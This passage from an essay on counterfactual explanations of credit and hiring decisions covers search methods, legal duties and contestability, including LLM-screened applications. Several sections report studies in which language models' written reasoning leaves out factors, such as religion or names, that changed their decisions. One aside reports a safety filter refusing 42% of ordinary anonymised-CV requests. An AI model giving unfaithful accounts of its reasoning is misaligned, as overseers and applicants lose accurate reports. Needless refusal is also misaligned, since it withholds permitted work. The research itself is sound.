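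A language model can also propose the changes. In *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (Tabei, 2026), the language model suggests five edits at a time. The program discards any that alter features a person cannot change, submits the rest to the closed decision model, and builds further edits on the promising ones. With 30 calls to the language model per person, the method found an average of 75 distinct valid counterfactuals across four datasets, using about 127 queries to the decision model. DiCE, an established tool for generating counterfactuals, found 21 with 10,000 queries. But DiCE's suggestions changed about two features, compared with about four for Tabei's, and DiCE took one second per person instead of nearly four minutes. The small number of queries is the more valuable result, because a refused applicant has little use for 75 suggestions.

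These searches still need information besides the model's answers. Tabei takes the distance scales from the training data, and Guerrero and Rojas start from training examples or from known averages and ranges. A consumer group that can query a lender's model but has no customer data would have to estimate these values.

### What else a good counterfactual needs

A near counterfactual can still be useless, so later researchers added requirements. The most obvious is that the person must be able to make the change. A program can hold features such as age fixed. But Amgoud and Cooper (2026) point out in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that there may then be no counterfactual left to report. Holding features fixed can also hide discrimination. If Wachter and colleagues had held race fixed, the two black students would have learned only about grades and test scores. It makes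 sense to fix such features when looking for advice, but to let them vary when checking whether a decision was lawful.

The new data must also be plausible. With image classifiers, a change to a picture that people can barely see may completely change the label. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples and find them with essentially the same mathematics as counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues suspected that the altered pictures lie slightly outside the range of real images, and concluded that a counterfactual must come from a world that is possible as well as close to the actual one. For loans, a program can compare each candidate counterfactual with real records and discard any that resemble none of them, such as a 25-year-old with 20 years in the same job.

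Wachter and colleagues recommended offering several alternatives, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks, reports that several diverse counterfactuals make a model easier to copy, which is a risk for the lender. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that this risk also depends on the distance function.

Causal links between features are harder to handle. If the applicant changes jobs to earn €40,000, her time with her current employer goes back to zero, and a lender that also scores job tenure may refuse her again. Wachter and colleagues deliberately ignored such links. They argued that one important use of a counterfactual is to find mistakes in the data, and a typing error in the income field does not affect job tenure. They also thought that an accurate causal model would be extremely hard to build and to explain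 to lay people. Both points are fair, but the first does not help someone who treats the counterfactual as advice. Other researchers use a causal model to calculate the least demanding real-world action, which requires knowing at least which features influence which. As Tabei notes, a producer with only black-box access often does not know this.

A lender can partly address the problem by stating when its advice holds. Günther and colleagues give an example using a decision tree trained on German credit data. Their "explanation card" states that the suggested action will work as long as the applicant does not open a checking account and her savings stay above 100 Deutschmarks. The card is only slightly longer than the counterfactual.

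### What a search cannot guarantee

Computer scientists have recently proved limits on how quickly any of these searches can find the nearest counterfactual. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) collected these results in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. A computer can find the nearest counterfactual quickly for decision trees and for simple weighted sums like the loan rule. For common neural networks and models that combine many trees, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no method can solve every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

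Artelt and colleagues proved that settling for a nearly optimal counterfactual does not make the search easier in the worst case. They scored each counterfactual by Wachter's formula, which combines the distance between the model's output and the target with the size of the change to the input. No fast method can guarantee a counterfactual whose score is within a factor of 2ⁿ of the best, where *n* is the size of the model (again unless P = NP). This holds for neural networks with a single hidden layer and for sums of decision trees. The proofs convert a classic hard problem, which asks whether any combination of yes-or-no choices satisfies a long list of conditions, into a search for a counterfactual.

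Companies may still be able to explain a complex model, because the proofs concern only the worst case and features with yes-or-no values. For continuous features such as income, the question is largely open. Artelt and colleagues themselves say that imperfect search methods often give useful explanations, and suggest aiming for a reasonable counterfactual instead of the best one.

Access to the model's structure can also make a guarantee practical. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) covers models made of many decision trees, which divide the possible inputs into boxes with one decision in each. A program works out the boxes once and indexes them. It can then find the nearest box with a different decision for any applicant, and in the experiments it did so quickly enough for interactive use. The general problem is hard, so the boxes must become unmanageable for some models, but the lender can find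 that out before it makes any promises.

Someone with only black-box access cannot work out the boxes. One query is enough to confirm that €40,000 would have led to approval, but for a complex model no practical number of queries can rule out a smaller change elsewhere. A bank that relies on such a search can truthfully write that this income would have been enough, but it should not claim that no smaller change would have led to approval.

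Amgoud and Cooper stated nine desirable properties of an explanation method as axioms and proved that some combinations are impossible. For example, no method can always give an answer, mention only values in the person's actual data, and guarantee that any change to those values alone would alter the decision. In the loan example, the lender would still refuse the applicant if her income fell, her missed payments rose, or both, so no part of her data meets that guarantee.

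The possible combinations give five types of counterfactual, and nearly all existing methods produce the least demanding one. It gives new values that change the decision if everything else stays the same. An income of €40,000 is an example, because with two missed payments it would score only 2. A more demanding type gives values that change the decision whatever happens to the other features. If a credit file can show at most four missed payments, an income of €85,000 guarantees approval, because the score would still be at least 17 − 12 = 5. The applicant could rely on that figure even if she fell behind again, but it is more than double €40,000. For some decisions, this type of counterfactual does not exist.

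### Feature importance and principal reasons

Other methods describe how much each feature mattered to the result. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for inputs close to the person's data and reports the formula's weights. If the lender's model returned scores, LIME would report that €10,000 of income adds 2 points and that a missed payment subtracts 3. These weights are closer to what the BGH and § 37a require than a single counterfactual is. They would also reveal two of the lender's three secret numbers, but the applicant still would not learn that she needed 5 points.

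For a model that isn't a simple sum, the weights depend on how wide an area the formula covers. Wachter and colleagues showed this with a curve of one variable, where formulas fitted over different ranges around the same point sloped in opposite directions. They then looked for an input that would bring the curve down to −10. The formula fitted most closely to the point gave −2.5, where the curve was at 91.5. A counterfactual search gave the correct input, 2.15.

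SHAP divides the gap between a person's score and a reference score among the features, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a version for refused loans. The program starts with the data of an approved applicant, swaps in the refused applicant's features one group at a time, and records how the score changes. It averages the changes over every possible order, because the effect of one feature can depend on the others. With six groups of features, this takes 64 runs of the model per reference applicant.

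The result depends heavily on the choice of reference. Compared with someone who earns €40,000, has no missed payments and scores 8, the loan applicant loses 2 points for income and 3 for her missed payment. Compared with someone who earns €60,000, has one missed payment and scores 9, she loses 6 points for income and none for the missed payment. If the lender averages the two comparisons, income accounts for 4 points and the missed payment for 1.5, so the main reason for her refusal is now her income instead of the missed payment. Replacing values can also produce combinations that no real person could have, and the method does not check for this.

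Lenders in the United States can use such a calculation to choose the principal reasons they must give a refused applicant. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons may relate only to factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason (*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026). The commentary doesn't set a number of reasons, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) advises that more than four are unlikely to help. An applicant can learn very little about the model from such a list, and nothing about how much the factors would have had to change for approval.

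| Method | What the loan applicant might learn | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | An income of €40,000 would have been enough | The missed payment, and how the factors compare |
| LIME | Near her data, €10,000 adds 2 points and a missed payment subtracts 3 | The pass mark, and whether the weights hold further away |
| SHAP | Compared with a certain approved applicant, she lost 2 points for income and 3 for the missed payment | What change would be enough, and how other references would alter the figures |
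| Principal reasons | Payment history and income counted against her | All amounts |

Every entry in the middle column is true of the same rule and the same applicant, so a lender is largely free to pick the one that suits it. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* warns that counterfactuals and principal reasons give decision makers this kind of unchecked power. A regulator could restrict that power without seeing the model's weights by requiring lenders to choose their distance function and reference applicants in advance, record these choices, and use them for everyone they refuse.

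## Explaining a language model's decision from its outputs

Employers increasingly use large language models to screen CVs, and a lender could use one to read loan applications. Organisations also use language models to write letters explaining decisions made by an ordinary rule system. The methods that search for counterfactuals in tabular data need columns such as income and missed payments, with a scale for each. A free-text application has no such columns or scales, and the model's answer may depend on the application's tone or the applicant's name as well as the facts.

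Anyone with black-box access can try to explain a language model's decision in three ways:

- edit the application and run the model again
- ask the model which change would have altered its answer
- read the reasoning the model wrote before it answered

Each of these could lead a lender to tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher income, but only the edit tests that claim.

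### Decisions that change from run to run

A language model usually picks each word or part of a word at random from the likely options, so the same application can get different answers. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) reports seven runs on the same 572 CVs. The shortlist changed by up to 18% with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and up to 30% with GPT-6 Luna, partly because these models often gave several candidates the same score at the cut-off.

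Users of some models can reduce randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, but the answers can still vary. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models marked the same Thai bar-exam essays three times at temperature zero. Claude 4.6 Opus gave practically the same marks each time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro did not.

The loan formula gave each applicant a fixed score, *f*(*x*), but for a language model *f*(*x*) is better treated as a probability of approval, with the applicant's decision as one draw. A counterfactual explanation then has to compare the approval rates for the original file and the altered one. If the model would approve an applicant's file in 60 of 100 runs and her decision was one of the 40 rejections, nothing in her data explains why she was rejected in that run rather than approved.

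### Editing the application and running it again

A name is the easiest part of an input to change without altering the rest. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*) made pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in first and last name, and asked fourteen models whether to advance each candidate to a phone screen. They used 24,024 paired postings per model. They found that the direction of the bias had reversed between model generations, so an employer's test of an older model is poor evidence about its replacement.

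A name can signal both sex and ethnicity, so a careless swap changes two things at once. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes a way around this. Its experiments draw on 320 first names with validated associations with a sex and an ethnic group, and keep the surname the same when only the sex should change. A tester can also delete the name altogether. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports this test on 60 Japanese CVs and five models, which favoured women. Nearly all of the effect disappeared with the name, whereas an instruction to be gender-neutral made no meaningful difference. (Deleting names had its own problem: GPT-4o's safety filter reacted badly to the privacy filter and refused 42% of the requests.)

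Other facts are harder to change one at a time. If a tester doubles the income in a loan application but leaves the job title as "trainee", the model may react to the mismatch instead of the income. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to write the edits and another to check them, and discarded 42% of the planned factors because of problems with the edits. Some odd combinations remained, such as an applicant called Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation.

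The tester should also try edits that shouldn't matter. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, filtered out cases in which trivial rewording changed the output for no apparent reason, for example by changing the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna. If swapping two sentences in a CV changes the approval rate as much as swapping the name does, the tester can't attribute the effect to the name.

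### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the model approves an application in 60 of 100 runs, and in 50 of 100 runs after the tester changes the name. The gap is 10 percentage points. With *n* runs of each version and approval rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual 95% interval for the gap is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

Here the square root is √(0.0024 + 0.0025) = 0.07, so the margin is about 14 points and the interval runs from roughly −4 to 24. It includes zero, so these 200 runs do not establish that the name had any effect. They do not show that it had none, either. The same two rates with more runs would settle the matter:

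| Runs of each version | Approvals | 95% interval for the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 and 50 | −4 to 24 |
| 400 | 240 and 200 | 3 to 17 |
| 1,000 | 600 and 500 | 6 to 14 |

Detecting a gap of 3 percentage points would take more than 2,000 runs of each version, but large effects need far fewer. Karvonen and colleagues found that the model Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 runs, and in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two of its parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Thirty runs of each version can leave a margin of error of 25 points either way, so it was sensible of them to count an edit as effective only if it changed the rate by at least 50 points.

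Arcuschin and colleagues ran each version of up to 2,500 loan applications once, instead of running one application many times, and looked only at the pairs with different decisions. An edit that has no effect should add about as many approvals as it removes. When the edit was a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 90 extra approvals in 2,500.

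That is strong evidence about the model's average behaviour, and a regulator would want it, but it does not show whether religion affected a particular applicant's result. To explain an applicant's refusal, the lender has to run her file many times, which need not be expensive. Karvonen and colleagues paid about $1 to $2 for a complete investigation of 5 to 15 edits, though detecting smaller effects would take more runs.

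### Asking the model what would have changed its answer

An auditor can ask a language model how an input would have to change for the model to decide differently. Researchers call the model's answer a self-generated counterfactual explanation. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) repeats the argument that counterfactuals suit right-to-explanation rules better than methods such as LIME and SHAP. But a self-generated counterfactual is useful only if the model can predict its own decisions.

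Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They built three small datasets on incomes, house prices and heart disease, each containing every combination of values for two to four features. This let them get a model's prediction for every possible input and look up the true nearest counterfactual.

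When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave one that changed the prediction, but it altered the input far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 changed the prediction every time on all three datasets, but overshot the nearest counterfactual by 16%, 42% and 50% of the dataset's full span. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases. This is as uninformative as telling a refused borrower that she would have got the loan with an income of €500,000.

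When asked for the smallest change that would alter the prediction, the models often proposed changes that were too small. On the income data, the share of counterfactuals that changed the prediction fell from 97% to 36% on average. Across all models and datasets, only 15% exactly matched a nearest counterfactual.

Mayne and colleagues also looked for the cause of these failures. Poor arithmetic did not explain them, because o3 picked the nearest of four candidates in all 1,000 trials. An unstable decision boundary was not the cause either, at least for Llama 3.3 70B, since 91% of its failed counterfactuals still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. None of the 30 DeepSeek-R1 70B reasoning texts they read included an attempt to predict the model's own answer. Telling the model to make this prediction raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

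Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, got better results with free text. They had ten open models edit film reviews and short statements just enough to change the model's own classification, and then had each model classify the edited text from scratch. With the basic prompt, the classification changed on 94% of the reviews for the largest Qwen 2.5 model and 3% for the smallest Llama model. Success rates rose by about 12 points with each doubling of model size.

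This does not contradict the 2025 result, because Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit was to the original text and could not check whether a smaller edit would have worked. When they had the models first list the words behind their verdict and then change only those, the edits generally became smaller and closer to what human annotators had marked as relevant, but the largest Qwen model's success rate on reviews dropped from 94% to 83%.

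Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Whether or not they do, a lender can treat the model's answer as a suggestion and test it by making the edit and running the file again, much as Tabei's program does with a separate decision model.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Researchers have doubted for years that the reasoning many language models write out before answering accurately explains their answers, although it looks like what the law asks for. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes two studies of the problem. A 2023 study found that models' explanations for biased answers left out the bias, and a 2025 study found that when reasoning models relied on a hint, their written reasoning mentioned this less than 20% of the time.

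Those experiments planted a cue in the prompt, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unplanted influences on seven models' decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model read a few applications and proposed factors that might matter. The researchers then tested each factor with paired edits and checked whether the written reasoning cited it. They reported a factor as unstated if it shifted decisions significantly and the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

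They found such factors in all seven models, with effects of about 1.5 to 6 percentage points. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names. In lending, two Gemma models approved formally written applications 3 to 4 points more often. In one pair of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 called the applicant's debt too high in one version and acceptable in the other, without mentioning religion in either.

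The method can only find factors that the proposing model suggests. It caught 85% of the biases that the researchers had hidden in a model's instructions. Its results also depend on what counts as citing a factor. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned an applicant's ethnicity, sometimes only to call it irrelevant, and the checking program tended to count this as disclosure.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the best case for believing models' explanations. They collected answers and explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions about health, business and ethics. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar question, with and without seeing its explanation. The gain is the percentage by which explanations reduced the predictors' error rate. For example, a rise in accuracy from 70% to 79% would cut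 the error rate from 30% to 21%, a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve. The researchers collected only one answer to each version, so the difference could be due to chance, though Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

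These results are compatible with those of Arcuschin and colleagues. An explanation that correctly names income and debt will help someone predict most loan decisions even if it omits a factor that changes 3 decisions in 100, but that factor may be the only one that matters for a discrimination complaint.

It is also unclear whether a model has special access to its own workings. The 2026 study found that a model's own explanations were only 2 to 4 points better than those of other models that had given the same answer. An auditor can measure an edit's effect directly by running the model on the edited input. Karvonen and colleagues instead trained small models to predict the effects of edits, and found that an outside model with the same training did equally well. They also gave a predictor three tools for reading a model's internal activity, and none improved its predictions.

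### When the language model only writes the letter

When a set of rules makes a decision and a language model explains it, the true reasons are known. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, shows that a letter explaining such a decision can be accurate and still fail the reader. A family applying for public housing in the United States has assets over the limit and also owns a suitable home, and either fact disqualifies it. Gemma 4 12B correctly explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit. If the family spends down its assets and reapplies, the housing authority will refuse it again because of the home.

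An explanation shows how to reverse a refusal only if it cites something from every independent reason for that refusal. Arunkumar checked 141,750 explanations by 20 models against seven rule systems. On refusals with several reasons, explanations by the five strongest models, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, met this condition 92% to 99% of the time. Explanations by models small enough to run on modest hardware met it 23% to 70% of the time. With four or more independent reasons, the strongest group averaged 84%.

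The test is lenient, because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would work. Arunkumar also had 13 models write to the applicant and applied exactly the changes they proposed. The advice worked in 8% to 56% of cases. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that models' explanations of their own decisions can be highly actionable even when their faithfulness is questionable. Arunkumar's models were explaining somebody else's rules rather than their own decisions, but the low success rates are a good reason to check any such advice before sending it.

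Asking the model to name every rule behind the refusal helped all the open models that had much room to improve, but asking it what the person should change did not. The best results came from computing all the reasons from the rules and giving them to the model to put into words. A reviewer's accuracy also depends on the question it is asked. GPT-6 Luna ranked a usable explanation above an unusable one only 62% of the time when Arunkumar had it rate whether the reasons were correct, but 97% of the time when he had it rate whether acting on the explanation would work. Guessing would give 50%.

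### What a controller can send

Of the three procedures, only editing the application and running it again could support an explanation under the GDPR, because the controller must describe the principles it "actually applied". A model's written reasoning can omit a factor that changed the decision, and the counterfactual it gives may be wrong. Both are useful for deciding which edits to try. A lender in the United States faces a similar problem if it copies its principal reasons from the model's reasoning, since those reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored.

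The letter should give approval rates rather than promise approval. For example, it could state that the system approved the application in 200 of 1,000 runs as submitted, and in 850 of 1,000 runs when only the income was changed to €40,000. It should name the model version and warn the applicant that the lender tested only certain changes, that other details in her application may also have counted against her, and that a new application could still fail.

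Even this letter would not satisfy German law, which also requires the lender to state the main weightings. A language model may have no fixed weightings to state, because the effect of one edit to a free-text application may depend on everything else in it. A lender that must state fixed weightings would do better to have the language model extract the facts and then use a simple formula to make the decision.

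## Whether the explanation helps the person who receives it

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one next time. Experiments on whether counterfactuals improve understanding have had mixed results. The debate over the other two aims relies mostly on argument, and the strongest doubts are about whether counterfactuals help people contest decisions.

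### Understanding the decision

People who invent ways to generate counterfactuals rarely try them out on users. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, cite a count in which only 7% of papers proposing such methods included any user evaluation. They ran their own experiment with 236 people recruited online, who estimated Dutch house prices with the help of a model. Each participant was in one of four groups, chosen at random:

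- no explanation
- SHAP scores for the importance of each feature
- a point counterfactual, which gave one set of changes that would have lowered the predicted price by €50,000
- an interval counterfactual, which gave a range of values for each feature

The loan applicant might receive an interval, such as "an income between €40,000 and €55,000 would have led to approval". She would then know that earning a little more than €40,000 would also have worked, which she would have to assume if given a point counterfactual.

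In the first part of the experiment, participants estimated the true price of 20 houses after seeing the model's prediction and, except in one group, an explanation. Compared with no explanation, intervals reduced the error by about 0.16 on the study's transformed scale, points by 0.12 and importance scores by 0.10. Only the reduction from intervals was significant. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from each other, so this is weak evidence that intervals are better than points.

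This part is also an odd test of understanding, since participants could improve their estimates just by staying close to the model's prediction. The second part was a better one. Participants saw 20 more houses without the prediction and had to guess what the model would predict. None of the explanations made a significant difference. In the last part, participants could either let the model estimate a price or do it themselves, and the interval group chose the model more often than the group without explanations. (The difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.)

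A refused applicant's task is more like the second part, because she needs to work out what the model would do with different data. Relying more on the model doesn't help her and could discourage her from questioning a bad decision. But a task about house prices is very different from a loan refusal, and someone whose own mortgage is at stake may read an explanation more carefully than an online participant earning £1.50.

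According to Röber and colleagues, several earlier experiments found that people performed better with point counterfactuals, while others found no measurable improvement. Participants tended to rate the explanations as useful. A lender that asks customers whether its letter was helpful may therefore get favourable answers even if the letter taught them nothing about the model.

### Changing the next decision

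In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan set out the conditions that must hold for a counterfactual to work as advice. The change in the data must correspond to something the person can do, and doing it must not change her other data. The lender must also still be using the same model when she reapplies.

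A new job resets the applicant's time with her employer, while waiting for a raise adds to it, so the same income can lead to different decisions. Suppose the lender's rule also adds half a point for each year with the current employer, and the pass mark is 6. An applicant with €30,000, one missed payment and two years in her job scores 6 − 3 + 1 = 4, so the lender truthfully tells her that €40,000 would have been enough. If she moves to a new employer for €40,000, she loses the point for her two years, scores 5, and the lender refuses her again. If she stays, €35,000 will be enough in two years, because she will then score 7 − 3 + 2 = 6.

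A loan applicant may not know that the lender counts her years in her job, because a short explanation leaves out most of what the model uses. Barocas and colleagues point out that people also change things for their own reasons. Someone who needs a new employer's health insurance won't stay in her old job to protect her chances of getting a loan.

Advice can also go wrong when a higher value is not always better. One example is a model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have stayed five or more. A person who overshoots that range could end up worse off. Most lenders also decide on an interest rate as well as on approval. A borrower who wants a cheap loan learns little from hearing how to qualify for an expensive one, and may not realise which loan the advice was about.

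Lenders retrain their models regularly, so an applicant may follow the advice and still be refused. The nearest counterfactual is especially fragile because it lies on the decision boundary. If an update is as likely to raise the required income as to lower it, an applicant who earns exactly the required €40,000 has a one in two chance of failing, even if the update is tiny. If the change in required income follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of €2,000, someone who earns €44,000 fails only about 2% of the time. The 2% depends on the assumed size of the update, and a model retrained after a recession could move much further. Barocas and colleagues note that the explanations may themselves contribute to these shifts, because if many borrowers follow the same advice, they change the data on which the lender trains its next model.

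A lender could avoid the problem by promising to honour the counterfactual even if its model changes, as Wachter and colleagues suggested, but it would then have to lend to people whom the newer model rates as bad risks. Adding a margin to the income it quotes would cost the lender less, but the applicant would then have to earn more than she strictly needed.

Better advice would also require the lender to know more about the applicant, such as her health, her family and her plans. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because the lender would have to invade her privacy to respect her autonomy. They suggest a legal duty to give explanations in the recipient's interest, like a lawyer's duty to a client, and studies of what earlier applicants did between a refusal and an approval. The studies seem more practical, because a lender already has the records, and a route that worked for people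 with similar files reflects side effects that a search through the model leaves out.

### What a true statement can hide

A truthful counterfactual can leave out a secret penalty for living in a certain area, so someone who wants to contest the decision needs another way to find it. Suppose the lender uses the original rule, with a pass mark of 5, but subtracts 1 point for a certain postcode. The applicant lives there, so with €30,000 and one missed payment she scores 2. The lender tells her truthfully that an income of €45,000 would have been enough. A neighbour just outside the area with the same income and payment record would need only €40,000, so the postcode raises the income she needs by €5,000.

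She might think of asking what would have happened if she had lived elsewhere, but the answer would reassure her wrongly:

| Income (one missed payment) | In the postcode | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| €30,000 | 2, refused | 3, refused |
| €40,000 | 4, refused | 5, approved |
| €45,000 | 5, approved | 6, approved |

Changing only the postcode changes the decision only at incomes from €40,000 to just under €45,000, so testing it at her real income or at €45,000 wouldn't reveal the penalty. If the lender has told her that €45,000 was the lowest income that would have worked, she can reveal the penalty with one more query, using an income of €40,000 and an address outside the area. Otherwise she also needs the result for €40,000 at her own address. If the system returned scores as well as decisions, changing the postcode at any income would reveal the missing point.

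The lender can run this query at any time but has no reason to send her the result. The applicant can run it only if the lender lets her test hypothetical data, and she would have to suspect the postcode and test it together with an income she doesn't have. She and her neighbour could compare letters, but with a real model they would probably differ in other ways that might account for the €5,000. A regulator or auditor with black-box access could fill in the whole table with six queries. Wachter and colleagues proposed something similar, an "auditing API" through which individuals or outside auditors could request counterfactuals, and noted that the lender would have to keep its old models for this to work.

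Discovering the penalty would not necessarily get this decision reversed, because at €30,000 the lender would have refused her with or without it. It would still matter when she reapplied, and § 37a of Germany's data protection act forbids using addresses in scoring anyway. An applicant in the same postcode who earns €42,000 has a much stronger case, because she was refused only because her postcode lowered her score from 5.4 to 4.4.

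### Who chooses the counterfactual

The lender can truthfully tell the applicant with €42,000 that she needed €3,000 more income, which is useful advice, or that she needed a different address, which gives her grounds for a complaint. Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that one counterfactual can rarely both advise a person and support a complaint, because most of the factors a lender isn't allowed to use are ones a person can't easily change.

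Searching for useful advice can therefore hide discrimination by accident, and a lender that wants to hide it can choose a harmless statement from the many true ones. Huang and Grote use the term "explanation hacking" for this. It is hard to police because every statement the lender sends is correct.

They argue that a person should be able to rely on any counterfactual that changes a forbidden factor, even if a smaller change elsewhere would also have reversed the decision. This is surely right, because which change counts as smallest depends on a distance function that the lender chose, and a rejected candidate's complaint about his race is no weaker if one more year of experience would also have got him the job.

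Finding such a counterfactual may take many attempts. A hiring model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her sex or only her race were changed, but accept her if both were changed and her record stayed the same. A check for discrimination therefore has to test changes singly and in combination, and the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of factors. Three yes-or-no factors give 7 sets of changes to try, and ten give 1,023. The postcode example is harder still, because the revealing query also changes the income.

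Huang and Grote propose giving the person a limited number of queries, which she chooses herself with help from a case worker. They discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder who was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. He knew his diagnosis and had good reports from earlier jobs, but he may not have realised that either was relevant to the test. A case worker could have suggested asking whether a better test result would have got him an interview.

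The proposal lets a case worker query the model, so the explanation is no longer chosen by the lender, which has an interest in choosing an unhelpful one. The number of queries is limited because each answer reveals a little more of the model. A few queries won't cover a thousand combinations of changes, so much depends on the case worker's experience. Someone who has handled fifty refusals by the same lender will know which combinations to try.

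### What lawyers make of technical explanations

Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber systematically reviewed research that tries to connect explainable AI with the law and concluded that most of it fails to do so, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers showed technical explanations to legal scholars and asked for their reasoning. The scholars found the explanations lacking in clarity, content and usefulness for exercising rights, though their attitudes ranged from sceptical to optimistic.

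Górski calls such explanations a "regulatory fiction". He bases this on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reached a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge has to set out the facts, the legal provisions and an argument connecting them, but nobody expects the judge to describe which neurons fired during deliberation. A Polish court that relies on an expert cannot simply state that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard.

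He also cites experiments in which lawyers and other intended users did not know how to interpret the output of tools such as LIME and SHAP. That evidence is weaker against counterfactuals, because people need no training to understand a sentence about an income of €40,000. But his argument about justification applies fully to counterfactuals. He quotes European guidelines under which a controller should explain why it considers each category of data pertinent. An honest lender that followed them would have to name the postcode and defend its use, but it could send the sentence about €45,000 without doing either.

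*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that explanations produced after a decision cannot help people genuinely contest it, because they have no formal relationship to the reasoning behind the output. This is a fair criticism of methods like LIME, which describe a simplified stand-in for the model, but it doesn't apply to counterfactuals, which report what the actual model returns for two inputs.

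### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) make a more precise objection in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They ask what would prove a lender wrong by its own standards. A lender wants to approve people whose chance of repaying is above some threshold, but it has only a model's estimate of that chance. They count a decision as wrong if the applicant's true data and true probability of repaying would have led to the opposite result.

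Suppose the lender refuses an applicant with €39,900 and would have approved her with €40,000. She objects that two such similar people should get the same decision. The counterfactual shows that the lender would treat them differently, so if she is right, the lender must be wrong about one of them. But perhaps the person with €40,000 should have been refused too. Her principle may also be too strict, because any cut-off separates some people who are nearly identical.

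Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for LIME and for Anchors, a method that looks for conditions sufficient to determine a decision. When these explanations conflict with common sense, they reveal that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's data. Nearly every model makes errors somewhere, and the decision about her may still be correct.

They name three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal. The first comes from training many equally good models on the same data. If 30 of 100 such models approve the applicant and 70 refuse her, at least 30 must be wrong about her, whichever answer is correct. This disagreement is good evidence that the outcome depended partly on an arbitrary choice of model. It doesn't show that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, since the 30 models that approved her may be the mistaken ones. An outsider with only black-box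 access can't produce this evidence, because it requires training other models on the same data.

The second kind is wrong data, and the third is relevant information that the model never considered. For example, a student whom a detector accuses of cheating can produce early drafts and a version history. A counterfactual can help by showing what the person needs to rebut. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a man is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not have done so if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, but he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. Once he knows that the prediction depended on his diet, he can contest it, provided he or his case worker knows enough about the disorder.

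The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should overturn a decision, and deliberately leave out discrimination. Huang and Grote require only enough evidence to start a review, and think counterfactuals are most powerful in discrimination cases. A person who would have got the job if she had been white doesn't need to prove that the employer misjudged her abilities.

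### Finding errors in the data

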